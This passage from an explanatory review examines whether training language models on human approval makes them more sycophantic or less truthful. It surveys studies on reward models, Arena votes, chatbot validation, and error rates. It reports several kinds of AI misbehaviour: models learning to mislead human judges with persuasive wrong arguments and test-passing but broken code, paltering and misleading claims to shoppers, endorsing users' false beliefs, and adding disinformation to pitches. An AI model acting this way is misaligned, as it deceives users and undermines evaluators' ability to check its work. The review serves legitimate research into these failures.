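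That ran against what some researchers expected. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that supervised fine-tuning teaches models to make things up because it trains them to imitate people who know facts the models don't. Reinforcement learning could then correct this with a reward that penalizes invention more heavily. On this account, InstructGPT's problem was that its reward penalized invention too lightly, because votes don't record how bad an error was.

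InstructGPT could also fail in the way critics of approval training fear. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it produced several theories, attributed some to experts, and only then mentioned the lack of hard scientific evidence. Ouyang and colleagues blamed a shortage of training prompts with false premises and believed that collecting more would dramatically reduce the problem. Their explanation is reasonable and typical of the signal-design view, but they didn't test it.

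GPT-4 provides better evidence about the approval stage. On TruthfulQA, the pretrained model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but OpenAI observed large improvements after RLHF. The company reports accuracy of around 60% with its measures against made-up facts, compared with 30% for an earlier version. Those measures included the comparisons based on users' flags and pairs that GPT-4 produced itself. To produce these pairs, GPT-4 listed the invented statements in an answer and rewrote it without them, repeating this up to five times if any remained.

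GPT-4 did equally well on average before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams. Together with the TruthfulQA gain, this suggests that RLHF added little knowledge but made the model more likely to choose a fact over a familiar saying, as supporters would predict. However, OpenAI didn't check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions.

GPT-4's calibration got worse after post-training. OpenAI compared the probability that the model gave to each option in a multiple-choice test with how often that option was correct. The two matched closely in the pretrained model and much less well in the post-trained one. The exact solution to the training objective suggests one way this could happen. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% and that answer is right 70% of the time. If the reward model scores it one point higher than the alternative, then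 at β = 1 its probability rises to 86%. The answer is still right 70% of the time, so the model has become overconfident without becoming less accurate.

Other models became less accurate on the same benchmark. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) compares models before and after RLHF on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA with 817 questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% across the models and both training algorithms. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains models by imitation, contributed most to the fall, but approval training didn't reverse it. RLHF therefore doesn't produce a gain like GPT-4's by default. OpenAI's use of comparisons aimed at factual errors may explain the difference, as may GPT-4's size or its other training data.

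Over-optimisation complicates all of these results. Comparing one model before and after training can't show whether the developer stopped near peak accuracy, or whether further training would have undone the gain.

### Error rates in later models

More recent figures show factual errors becoming less common in OpenAI's products, at least on the company's own tests. The table gives results from OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which compares two GPT-5 models with two older ones.

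| Model | Claims that were incorrect | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

Some of gpt-5-main's advantage over GPT-4o may come from making fewer claims, but that can't explain much of the gap between gpt-5-thinking and o3, because those two models made nearly the same number of correct claims per response.

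OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on conversations users had flagged for factual errors, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims. Suppose a model makes 20 claims per response and gets 5% of them wrong. If errors are independent, 64% of its responses contain at least one. The figure is also 64% for a model that makes 25 claims and gets 4% wrong. The second model is better for a reader who cares about each claim, but no better for one who wants a response with no mistakes.

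OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) reports a larger improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on three sets of difficult prompts. One set came from conversations that users had flagged, which could favour the new model if the older one had made some of the flagged mistakes. But error rates fell about as much on ordinary fact-heavy conversations and on medical, legal and financial questions, so this selection can't explain all of the improvement. A language model with web access graded the answers, so its errors also affect the figures.

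An outside test gives a less flattering picture of GPT-5.5. According to the technology news site The Decoder, it had the highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, with 57% of answers correct. But when it didn't get a question right, it was much more likely than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. It did so 86% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus. GPT-5.5 therefore answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly and declined only 6%.

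None of these comparisons isolates the effect of feedback. Between generations, a developer may change the pretraining data, the model's size, the amount of reasoning, the use of search and the mixture of rewards all at once. To measure the effect of feedback, OpenAI would have to publish results for the same model with and without it. The trend counts against any claim that products trained partly on human judgements must become less accurate over time, but it doesn't show that those judgements caused the improvement.

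### If annotators favour agreement too

Supporters of feedback, including OpenAI, are often wary of users' ratings. Ryan Lowe, who helped lead the InstructGPT project, went further after the GPT-4o update and called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. Both positions are compatible with using feedback from trained annotators.

However, annotators may have the same bias, as the crowdworkers' votes in HH-RLHF suggest. Supporters can point to the much weaker preference in Community Alignment as a sign that how developers collect votes matters. But they need to say beforehand what counts as a well-built signal, because if they call a signal good only after it has produced an accurate model, no failure could count against their view.

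Developers can measure reward tilt before training, use it to predict whether sycophancy will rise or fall, and then check the prediction against the trained model.

Shapira and colleagues' two explanations for the bias also call for different fixes. Sources and time should help annotators who share the user's mistake, but would do little for those who know the user is wrong and find agreement kinder. Those annotators need an instruction to put accuracy first. Researchers could test both fixes by showing the same pairs of answers to several groups of annotators and varying at random who gets the sources and who gets the instruction. If annotators still preferred false endorsements under both, improving how votes are collected wouldn't be enough, and developers would have to get their judgements of accuracy from something other than votes.

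## What people reward when they compare answers

A vote doesn't record the voter's reasons, and two answers usually differ in many ways. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chose Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes, not a name early in the alphabet, but a standard reward model initially gives both explanations equal weight. With thousands of votes, researchers can record how the answers in each pair differ and estimate how much each difference shifts the votes.

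### Features that win votes

The founding study of this kind is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, mostly by researchers at Anthropic. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the company's set of crowdworker votes. GPT-4 then compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written, friendlier or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression estimated how much each feature counted:

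$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big)$$

Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B does and 0 if they tie. The regression estimates the weight αᵢ, and σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The analysis was Bayesian, meaning that it started from the assumption that the weights were probably small and as likely to be negative as positive, then updated that assumption using the votes.

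The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of votes it hadn't seen. A 52-billion-parameter reward model built from the same data managed about 72%, so the features seem to leave out little that a reward model could use. No single feature raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to more than about 56%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was a stronger one in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

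Because the weights add up, a preference for truth and a preference for agreement can cancel out. If each had a weight of 0.24, which alone would give an answer 56% of the votes, a truthful correction and a false endorsement that were otherwise alike would each get half the votes.

The agreement label also covers answers that agree with a user's true beliefs or fit their preferences, such as a meatless recipe for a vegetarian. If GPT-4 often mislabelled which answer was more truthful, the regression would tend to underestimate the weight people gave to truth and attribute some of it to features that accompany truth, such as good writing.

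The researchers also tested whether a reward model passes this preference on. They used the reward model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 drafts from an earlier Claude model. Anthropic had trained that reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. When it picked from more drafts, the chosen response was less likely to change a factual answer to suit the user or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model more often repeated users' mistakes and gave biased feedback, meaning warmer comments on an argument when the user likes it. In a second training run with a different reward model, the model gave biased feedback and changed its answers more often, but there was no clear trend in how often it repeated users' mistakes.

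Optimising against these reward models increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier stages of training also contribute. But the Claude 2 reward model could have discouraged it more. When the researchers began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for the truth and the assistant agreed to give it, selecting answers with the same reward model consistently produced less sycophantic ones.

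### When the user is wrong

In the same study, an experiment on 266 misconceptions isolates the choice between agreeing with a mistaken user and correcting them. The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight difficulty levels by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The easiest level includes "climate change is a hoax" and the hardest includes "the sun is yellow when viewed from space." For each misconception, they generated 4,096 sycophantic replies and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

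Claude 2's reward model preferred these polished endorsements to a bare correction 95% of the time. Some of that must be a preference for explanation, because the bare correction gave no reasons. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the model usually preferred it, but at the hardest level it still preferred the endorsement 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also mostly chose the explained corrections, but less reliably as difficulty rose. They were judging answers to someone else's question, so if the author-coupling conjecture is right, people who hold these beliefs prefer endorsements more than this result suggests.

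The hardest level may exaggerate the problem. The researchers warn that some of their "misconceptions" may be true, and sorting by Claude 2's probabilities would tend to put those at the hard end. Still, besides people wrongly preferring an endorsement, the reward model can also fail to choose a truthful answer. For the hardest misconceptions, the researchers had it choose among 4,096 drafts from a model instructed to be sycophantic. It chose a sycophantic draft for about 75% of them, while a perfect judge of truth would have had to do so for only about 25%. The reward model therefore passed over an available truthful draft for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions.

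This choice comes up less often in ordinary conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for it in their three sets of human votes. They used a language model to flag answers that wrongly accepted a claim and, separately, answers that wrongly challenged one. The win rates below are calculated from the shares they published.

| Votes | Pairs in which only one answer wrongly agreed | How often that answer won | Pairs in which only one answer wrongly objected | How often that answer won |
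|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 20% | 55% | 9% | 26% |
| HH-RLHF | 15% | 58% | 14% | 41% |
| Community Alignment | 13% | 50% | 3% | 39% |

Across all pairs, the preferred answer was only 0.1 to 2.3 percentage points more likely than the other to agree wrongly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues take this as evidence against the simple account that people's votes teach models to flatter. But the difference is small partly because in most pairs the two answers don't differ in whether they agree wrongly, and the amplification argument depends on the pairs where they do. A 55% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.2 and a 58% win rate to about 0.3, so the 60% in the earlier worked examples was slightly high. Grading errors probably pull these win rates towards 50%. When two other language models repeated the grading, any two of the three graders agreed on whether an answer was wrongly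 agreeable only 71% to 78% of the time.

In Chatbot Arena, answers that wrongly challenged the user lost 74% of the time, while answers that wrongly agreed won slightly more often than they lost. Voters therefore do seem to respond to who is right, but a model that can't tell whether the user is right would learn from these votes that agreeing is safer.

The user's attitude also matters. When Chatbot Arena users made a false claim but seemed open to disagreement, the less agreeable answer had a small advantage of 3.5 points. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable answer still had an advantage of 6.7 points in such cases.

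Besides votes, information about the user can make a model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also sent 14 models some 3,300 messages in which invented users pressed false, disputed or unverifiable claims. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate at which the models wrongly agreed by 7 percentage points on average, without any further training. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and a profile of a different user had little effect. A chatbot that remembers its users may therefore become more sycophantic even if its developer never changes the reward.

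AI judges can introduce the bias too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write a grading guide for supportiveness, and the guide penalised answers that "challenge the user's position". They wrote guides for 20 such values, picked because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy, and trained copies of a small Llama model on them. These copies wrongly agreed 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for copies trained to prioritise the opposite values. With randomly chosen values, the difference varied in direction.

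### How much accuracy counts

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) found more encouraging results in a much larger set of votes. Their paper, *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, covers 128,317 comparisons of answers from 105 models, made on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) in mid-2024 and mid-2025. A language model, GLM 5.2, scored the factual accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers then estimated how much voters valued accuracy compared with 13 features of style, such as length, tables and emoji, while allowing for differences between models, prompts and users.

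Accuracy was the most valued attribute. For the average user and prompt, an answer scored 7 beats an otherwise similar answer scored 3 about 73% of the time. The estimates also give the chance that a perfect answer beats a flawed one:

| Score of the flawed answer | Chance that a perfect answer wins |
|---|---|
| 9 | 53% |
| 7 | 57% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 1 | 95% |

Voters strongly reject answers that are badly wrong but hardly notice or mind small errors. An answer can score 7 with a minor error or an unsupported claim, and in a medical answer that error could be a wrong dose. As models improve, fewer of their answers will be badly wrong, so accuracy may decide fewer votes. In these data, GLM 5.2 already gave both answers the same score in nearly four in ten of the comparisons that voters didn't mark as "both bad".

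The accuracy scores are uncertain. When Claude Opus 4.8 rescored a sample of the answers GLM 5.2 had scored, the two models put 81% in the same band (low, middle or high), but Claude agreed with only 46% of GLM 5.2's middle scores. For creative or subjective prompts with nothing to check, GLM 5.2 scored consistency and whether the answer followed instructions, so "accuracy" partly means doing what the user asked. Language models may also give higher scores to the polished answers that voters favor, in which case polish explains some of voters' apparent preference for accuracy.

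More importantly, none of the 13 features measured agreement with the user. The study shows that voters prefer accurate answers in general, but voters who hold a false belief could still prefer an answer that endorses it to one that corrects it.

Users also vary widely around the average. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight, while a user at the 75th percentile gives it 1.6 times the average weight. The 16% figure assumes that nobody prefers inaccuracy. Without that assumption, the data are equally consistent with 10% of users mildly preferring less accurate answers. The researchers also didn't follow individuals over time, so they can't distinguish people who never care about accuracy from people who didn't care on one occasion. Errors by GLM 5.2 could also make users look more indifferent than they are.

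Fradkin and colleagues then simulated a router, a program that chooses which of ten models' answers to show each user. They estimated that users would prefer the router's answers 65% of the time over those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average voter. But the models the router chose averaged 63 on a benchmark index, while Gemini scored 70.

The index averages seven tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming into one score per model. It doesn't measure whether a given answer is true, so choosing a model with a lower score doesn't necessarily mean giving up truth to suit people's tastes. Models with higher scores tended to give more accurate answers, with a correlation of 0.66, but differences between models explained only 9% of the variation in judged accuracy. The rest was variation among answers from the same model, so a lower-ranked model can easily give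 the more accurate answer to a particular question. The router also counted accuracy among the things each user wanted.

### Confidence, length and links

Readers who can't check a claim may judge it by how it sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using hidden instructions to make an earlier generation of models write either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, another marked their errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves.

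The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when answers were assertive. They also marked more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers. Training a model on such judgements would teach it to sound confident, and could even teach it to treat caution as an error.

In another test, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a question with an answer to a different one. The crowdworkers rated these answers as less factual, even though the mismatch didn't affect whether the claims were true and the instructions said to judge them in absolute terms. They seem to have let their overall impression of an answer influence how they judged its facts. If so, asking annotators to grade accuracy separately from quality wouldn't fully separate the two.

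Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality were strongly correlated, at 0.68, but this doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings, because better answers may simply sound more confident. When Fradkin and colleagues held judged accuracy fixed in the Arena votes, assertive and tentative wording had only small average effects. Confidence may therefore matter more because it keeps people from noticing mistakes than because they enjoy it.

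Length had a clearer effect. An answer one standard deviation longer won 60% of the time on the average prompt, with accuracy and other features held fixed. Judging by the spread of lengths in the data, that is roughly three times as long. The extra length helped slightly more than raising the accuracy score from 7 to a perfect 10, so a long answer with a minor error would narrowly beat a perfect answer a third of its length. About 9% of users, however, prefer shorter answers.

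Voters disagreed more about formatting. Adding a table raised an answer's chance of winning to 54% for a user with average tastes, but an estimated 42% of users would rather not have one. Emoji were similarly divisive, with 46% of users disliking them.

Users disagreed most about links, with some strongly attracted to them and others put off. Fradkin and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro what each simulated user liked and estimated that the user would prefer the resulting answer to an ordinary one 68% of the time. Links accounted for 42% of the gain and changes in accuracy for very little. The estimate gives a link the same value whether or not it works, and the researchers warn that some of the added links may not work. Anthropic's crowdworkers had already shown that people reward dead links when they don't click them. A working link can mislead in the same way if the page doesn't support the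 claim, because a reader has to open and read it to find out.

### Trusting a chatbot that takes your side

Votes between two answers don't show how people react when they see only one, which is how most people use a chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to single answers that give advice about personal conflicts. Such conflicts often have no factual answer, so the results concern validation more than accuracy.

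They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the paper reports that the models' rate was "48% higher" than that of human advisers, which was 39%. The 48 appears to mean percentage points, because the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. That would put the models at about 87%, whereas a relative increase would put them at 58%. These rates exclude replies that took no clear position, which were the majority.

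In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues compared replies that took the user's side with replies that didn't. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who talked to the agreeable version rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

These percentages are relative changes in average ratings, so the 13% figure doesn't mean that 13% more people would return. Average willingness to return rose by 0.61 points on the seven-point scale, from roughly 4.7 to 5.3. The difference is modest, but it favors the agreeable version, so approval would not help detect sycophancy. The agreeable version also left people more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends.

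*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one and included no neutral version. The disapproving chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some people probably gave that chatbot low ratings because it was unfair to them. A balanced adviser might have lost less approval, or none. The participants also only reported their intentions, and the researchers didn't observe whether anyone came back.

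People didn't seem to notice the bias. They described the agreeable chatbot as objective or fair about as often as they did the disapproving one. Users who want an honest second opinion may therefore reward flattery because they mistake it for one.

### When the reader can't check

People can reward only the accuracy they recognise, so they can prefer an answer that agrees with them on particular questions even if accuracy matters most on average. Suppose an answer loses 1 point of reward if the reader thinks it is wrong, about the gap between accuracy scores of 7 and 3 in the Arena votes, and gains 0.4 points for agreeing with the user.

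Some users with a false belief will recognise their mistake when an answer points it out, as with a slip in arithmetic. The correction then leads by 0.6 points and wins about 65% of votes. But the user who believes in antibiotics for a cold may think the correction is wrong. If so, they take a point off it, and the endorsement leads by 1.4 points and wins about 80% of votes. If users recognise the mistake on four questions out of five, corrections win 56% of votes overall.

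Suppose a model initially endorses false beliefs in 20% of its answers to both kinds of question, and the reward model learns how people vote on each kind. The table shows how often the ideal policy would endorse the false belief, with a larger β again meaning more pressure.

| | Before training | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can recognise the mistake | 20% | 12% | 7% |
| Users can't recognise the mistake | 20% | 50% | 80% |
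| All questions | 20% | 20% | 22% |

A developer who tracked only the overall rate would see almost no change, even as false endorsements became much more common on the questions where users are least able to catch them.

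## Experiments that train models on approval and measure truth

The most direct way to find out how training on approval affects a model's accuracy is to check its answers against known facts before and after the training. Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward tilt predicts sycophancy by selecting among finished drafts, without training the model, but several other groups have trained the model itself. Training takes thousands of judgements, which few research groups can afford to buy from people. Most of these experiments therefore use small models and get the judgements from a reward model, a program or another language model.

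### More approval without more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on two tasks with known correct answers, then hired people to judge the outputs.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The researchers gave the policy, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and it had to choose one and argue for it. They trained the policy once against a task-specific reward model, trained on people's verdicts on such arguments, and once against a general one, trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

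In the second task, a coding model of the same size wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. Because judges in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, the researchers instead rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest APPS tests. This reward correlated more strongly with the judges' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

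After training, 35 experienced readers judged the arguments and 10 students with Python experience judged the programs, without knowing which version of the model had produced them. The readers had three minutes and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
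|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval is the share of outputs that judges accepted as correct, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that they accepted. Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions it failed. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

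The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless. The model's outputs had changed. Before training, the model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer, or invented evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was relevant. Its wrong programs were also harder to read and more likely to pass the judges' own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's clearer program failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the official ones.

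Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness, which made them more accurate and raised the false positive rate much less. On QuALITY, judges often said they were unsure, because this reward did not depend on how well the model explained its answers. The result suggests that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

### What the reward model could see

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, who had planned to build on this work, found a more specific problem with the reward. They describe it in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). When they re-ran the QuALITY training, the policy learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time, so they went through the code.

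Neither reward model received the story. Each received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, so it could score how convincing the argument sounded but could not check it against the story. The policy did receive the story, but the code cut it to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average story's length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to settle the question.

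If a policy usually can't find the right answer and its reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, it can learn little except how to persuade. The training on true correctness doesn't rule out this explanation, because its reward differed from the others both in leaving out human tastes and in using the right answer.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, had the policy argue before answering, and made some smaller fixes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. This result is some of the best evidence for the signal-design view, because a reward learned from human preferences made the policy much more accurate once the reward model had the relevant facts.

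The rerun changed several things at once, however. To separate their effects, Chandna and colleagues again hid the story from the reward model and shortened it for the policy, but kept the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the story mattered. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which it had done with the original code. The missing text therefore can't explain that fall by itself, although the article's summary attributes the fall entirely to it. The newer model, the instruction to argue first or one of the smaller fixes must have contributed.

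They also tested only one of the three set-ups and ran no human study, partly because each run used eight high-end processors for about three days. So nobody knows whether the more accurate policy's remaining errors became more convincing. Suppose they did, by as much as in the original experiment. Before training, 51% of answers are wrong and judges accept 46.7% of those, so accepted errors make up 24% of all answers. After training, 28% are wrong and judges accept 70.2% of those, or 20% of all answers. People would accept slightly fewer errors overall but find each one harder to spot.

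Wen's team replied that the missing information was part of the design. They argued that people with limited time can't check a long article against every answer, and that many companies can't afford to train on long inputs. The first point has some merit, since a real annotator may well not open the source, but the judges in the human study did have the passage. An appendix table in the original paper lists the task-specific reward model's inputs without the story, but the paper presents the set-up as standard and doesn't discuss the omission or mention that the stories given to the policy were cut short. The QuALITY result is better read as showing what happens when the reward can't distinguish true answers from false ones.

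This criticism applies less to the programming result. The experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that judges found hard to read. The critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, and they didn't repeat the training. But the training reward for programs came from two unit tests rather than human votes, so the result shows that a policy trained to pass a superficial check can also pass review by people who check in a similar way.

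### Sycophancy at each stage of training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) avoided an artificial set-up by examining three small models whose developers had trained them for general use and published a copy from each stage of training. In the test closest to factual accuracy, a simulated user raised four increasingly forceful objections to the models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one.

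| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Preference training, with DPO or a similar method, made two of the models firmer and one less firm. This test and two others, which covered agreement with opinions and flattering personal advice, gave nine comparisons. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of them, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest rise was in Tülu 3's agreement with users' opinions, from 84.8% to 92.0%. Most of the sycophancy was already there after supervised fine-tuning.

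These results count against the idea that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in every model. They are weaker evidence about the effects of human approval. Developers of open models often have language models choose the preferred answers, so a harmless preference stage may not show what training on people's choices would do. Developers also often use other chatbots' answers for supervised fine-tuning, and some of those chatbots were themselves trained on approval. A model could learn to be agreeable from those answers before its own preference training began.

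After preference training, OLMo 3 went through a stage that rewarded answers software could verify as correct, and it became more sycophantic again. Its agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't necessarily teach it to keep those answers when a user objects.

Comparing a model before and after a training stage also can't show which part of the stage caused a change. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with grading guides for opposite values was better controlled, because the copies they compared differed mainly in what the guides rewarded.

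### A shop assistant that knows the product is wrong

A model can give a false answer because it doesn't know the truth, or because its training has weakened the link between what it knows and what it tells the user. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure the second problem. They took their title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth. Their bullshit index is

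$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

Here p is the probability the model gives to a statement when asked about it in a multiple-choice question. The claim, y, is 1 if the model tells the user the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false. The correlation between p and y is r.

Suppose a shop's AI assistant gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 to four statements about the shop's products. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it also asserts the third, the correlation falls to 0.58 and the index rises to 0.42. If it asserts one likely statement and one unlikely one and denies the other two, the index is 1. An assistant that always stated the opposite of what it believed would also have an index of 0, because its claims would still depend entirely on its beliefs. A low index is therefore a good sign only if the correlation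 is positive.

Liang and colleagues applied the index to 1,200 shopping scenarios. In each, a user wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices of three products, while the assistant has information about their features. Each scenario has three versions: the cheapest product has the feature, lacks it, or comes with no information about it. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 told the user that the product had the feature.

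| What the assistant's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

An older Llama 2 model changed in much the same way. Its bullshit index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting what it knew about the products, not more confused about them. The results are consistent with this, although the probability a model assigns to a multiple-choice answer is only a rough measure of what it believes.

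They also counted four kinds of misleading language in the shopping scenarios and in BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 assistant roles.

| Category | Meaning | Increase in shopping | Increase in BullshitEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language with no substance | 39.8% | 9.4% |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead by leaving something out | 57.8% | 7.9% |
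| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim | 26.8% | 9.9% |
| Unverified claims | Confident claims without evidence | 55.6% | 9.4% |

An adviser palters by praising a fund's strong past returns and leaving out its high risks. In the shopping scenarios, the estimated harm to the user from paltering also rose, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the paper's scale of how well purchases turned out, while the harm from an unverified claim stayed between 0.5 and 0.6. Checking only for false statements would miss paltering, the most harmful category.

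The counts for these four categories are much less certain than the results about product features. A language model assigned the categories, and people asked to do the same barely agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model matched the majority human label 70% to 90% of the time. The claims about features can be checked against the product information, although a language model still had to interpret the replies.

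The shopping scenarios also make deception unusually rewarding, because the user can't see the feature and is most satisfied to hear that the cheapest product has it. The much smaller increases on BullshitEval are probably a better guide to what the same training does elsewhere. Liang and colleagues took the trained models from their earlier work on hindsight feedback, and the main text of *Machine Bullshit* doesn't identify who rated the answers during training. It describes the aim as immediate user satisfaction, so the experiment concerns the kind of feedback users give before they find out whether an answer was true.

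### Competing for an audience

Companies and campaigns may also train models on the reactions of people who read a model's messages but never talk to it. El and Zou (2025) simulated this in *Moloch's Bargain*. Two models with about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles.

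For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who each commented on the messages and chose one. El and Zou trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful and used GPT-4o to check every message against its source for false claims.

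| Share of messages with false claims | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The abstract reports the changes in relative terms, which makes them sound larger. Qwen's "188.6% more disinformation" on social media is a rise from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. That increase is too large to be chance, but the sales results are much weaker. Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation is about five extra pitches in 1,024, roughly what random variation could produce.

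The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, also reported in the abstract, is for Llama. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times. In two of those checks it flagged 2.54% of them both before and after training, so the whole rise comes from the remaining check. The abstract pairs this rise with a 6.3% sales gain that came from the other training method. The reported spreads cover only the variation between these repeated checks. Retraining each model from the start would probably show more variation.

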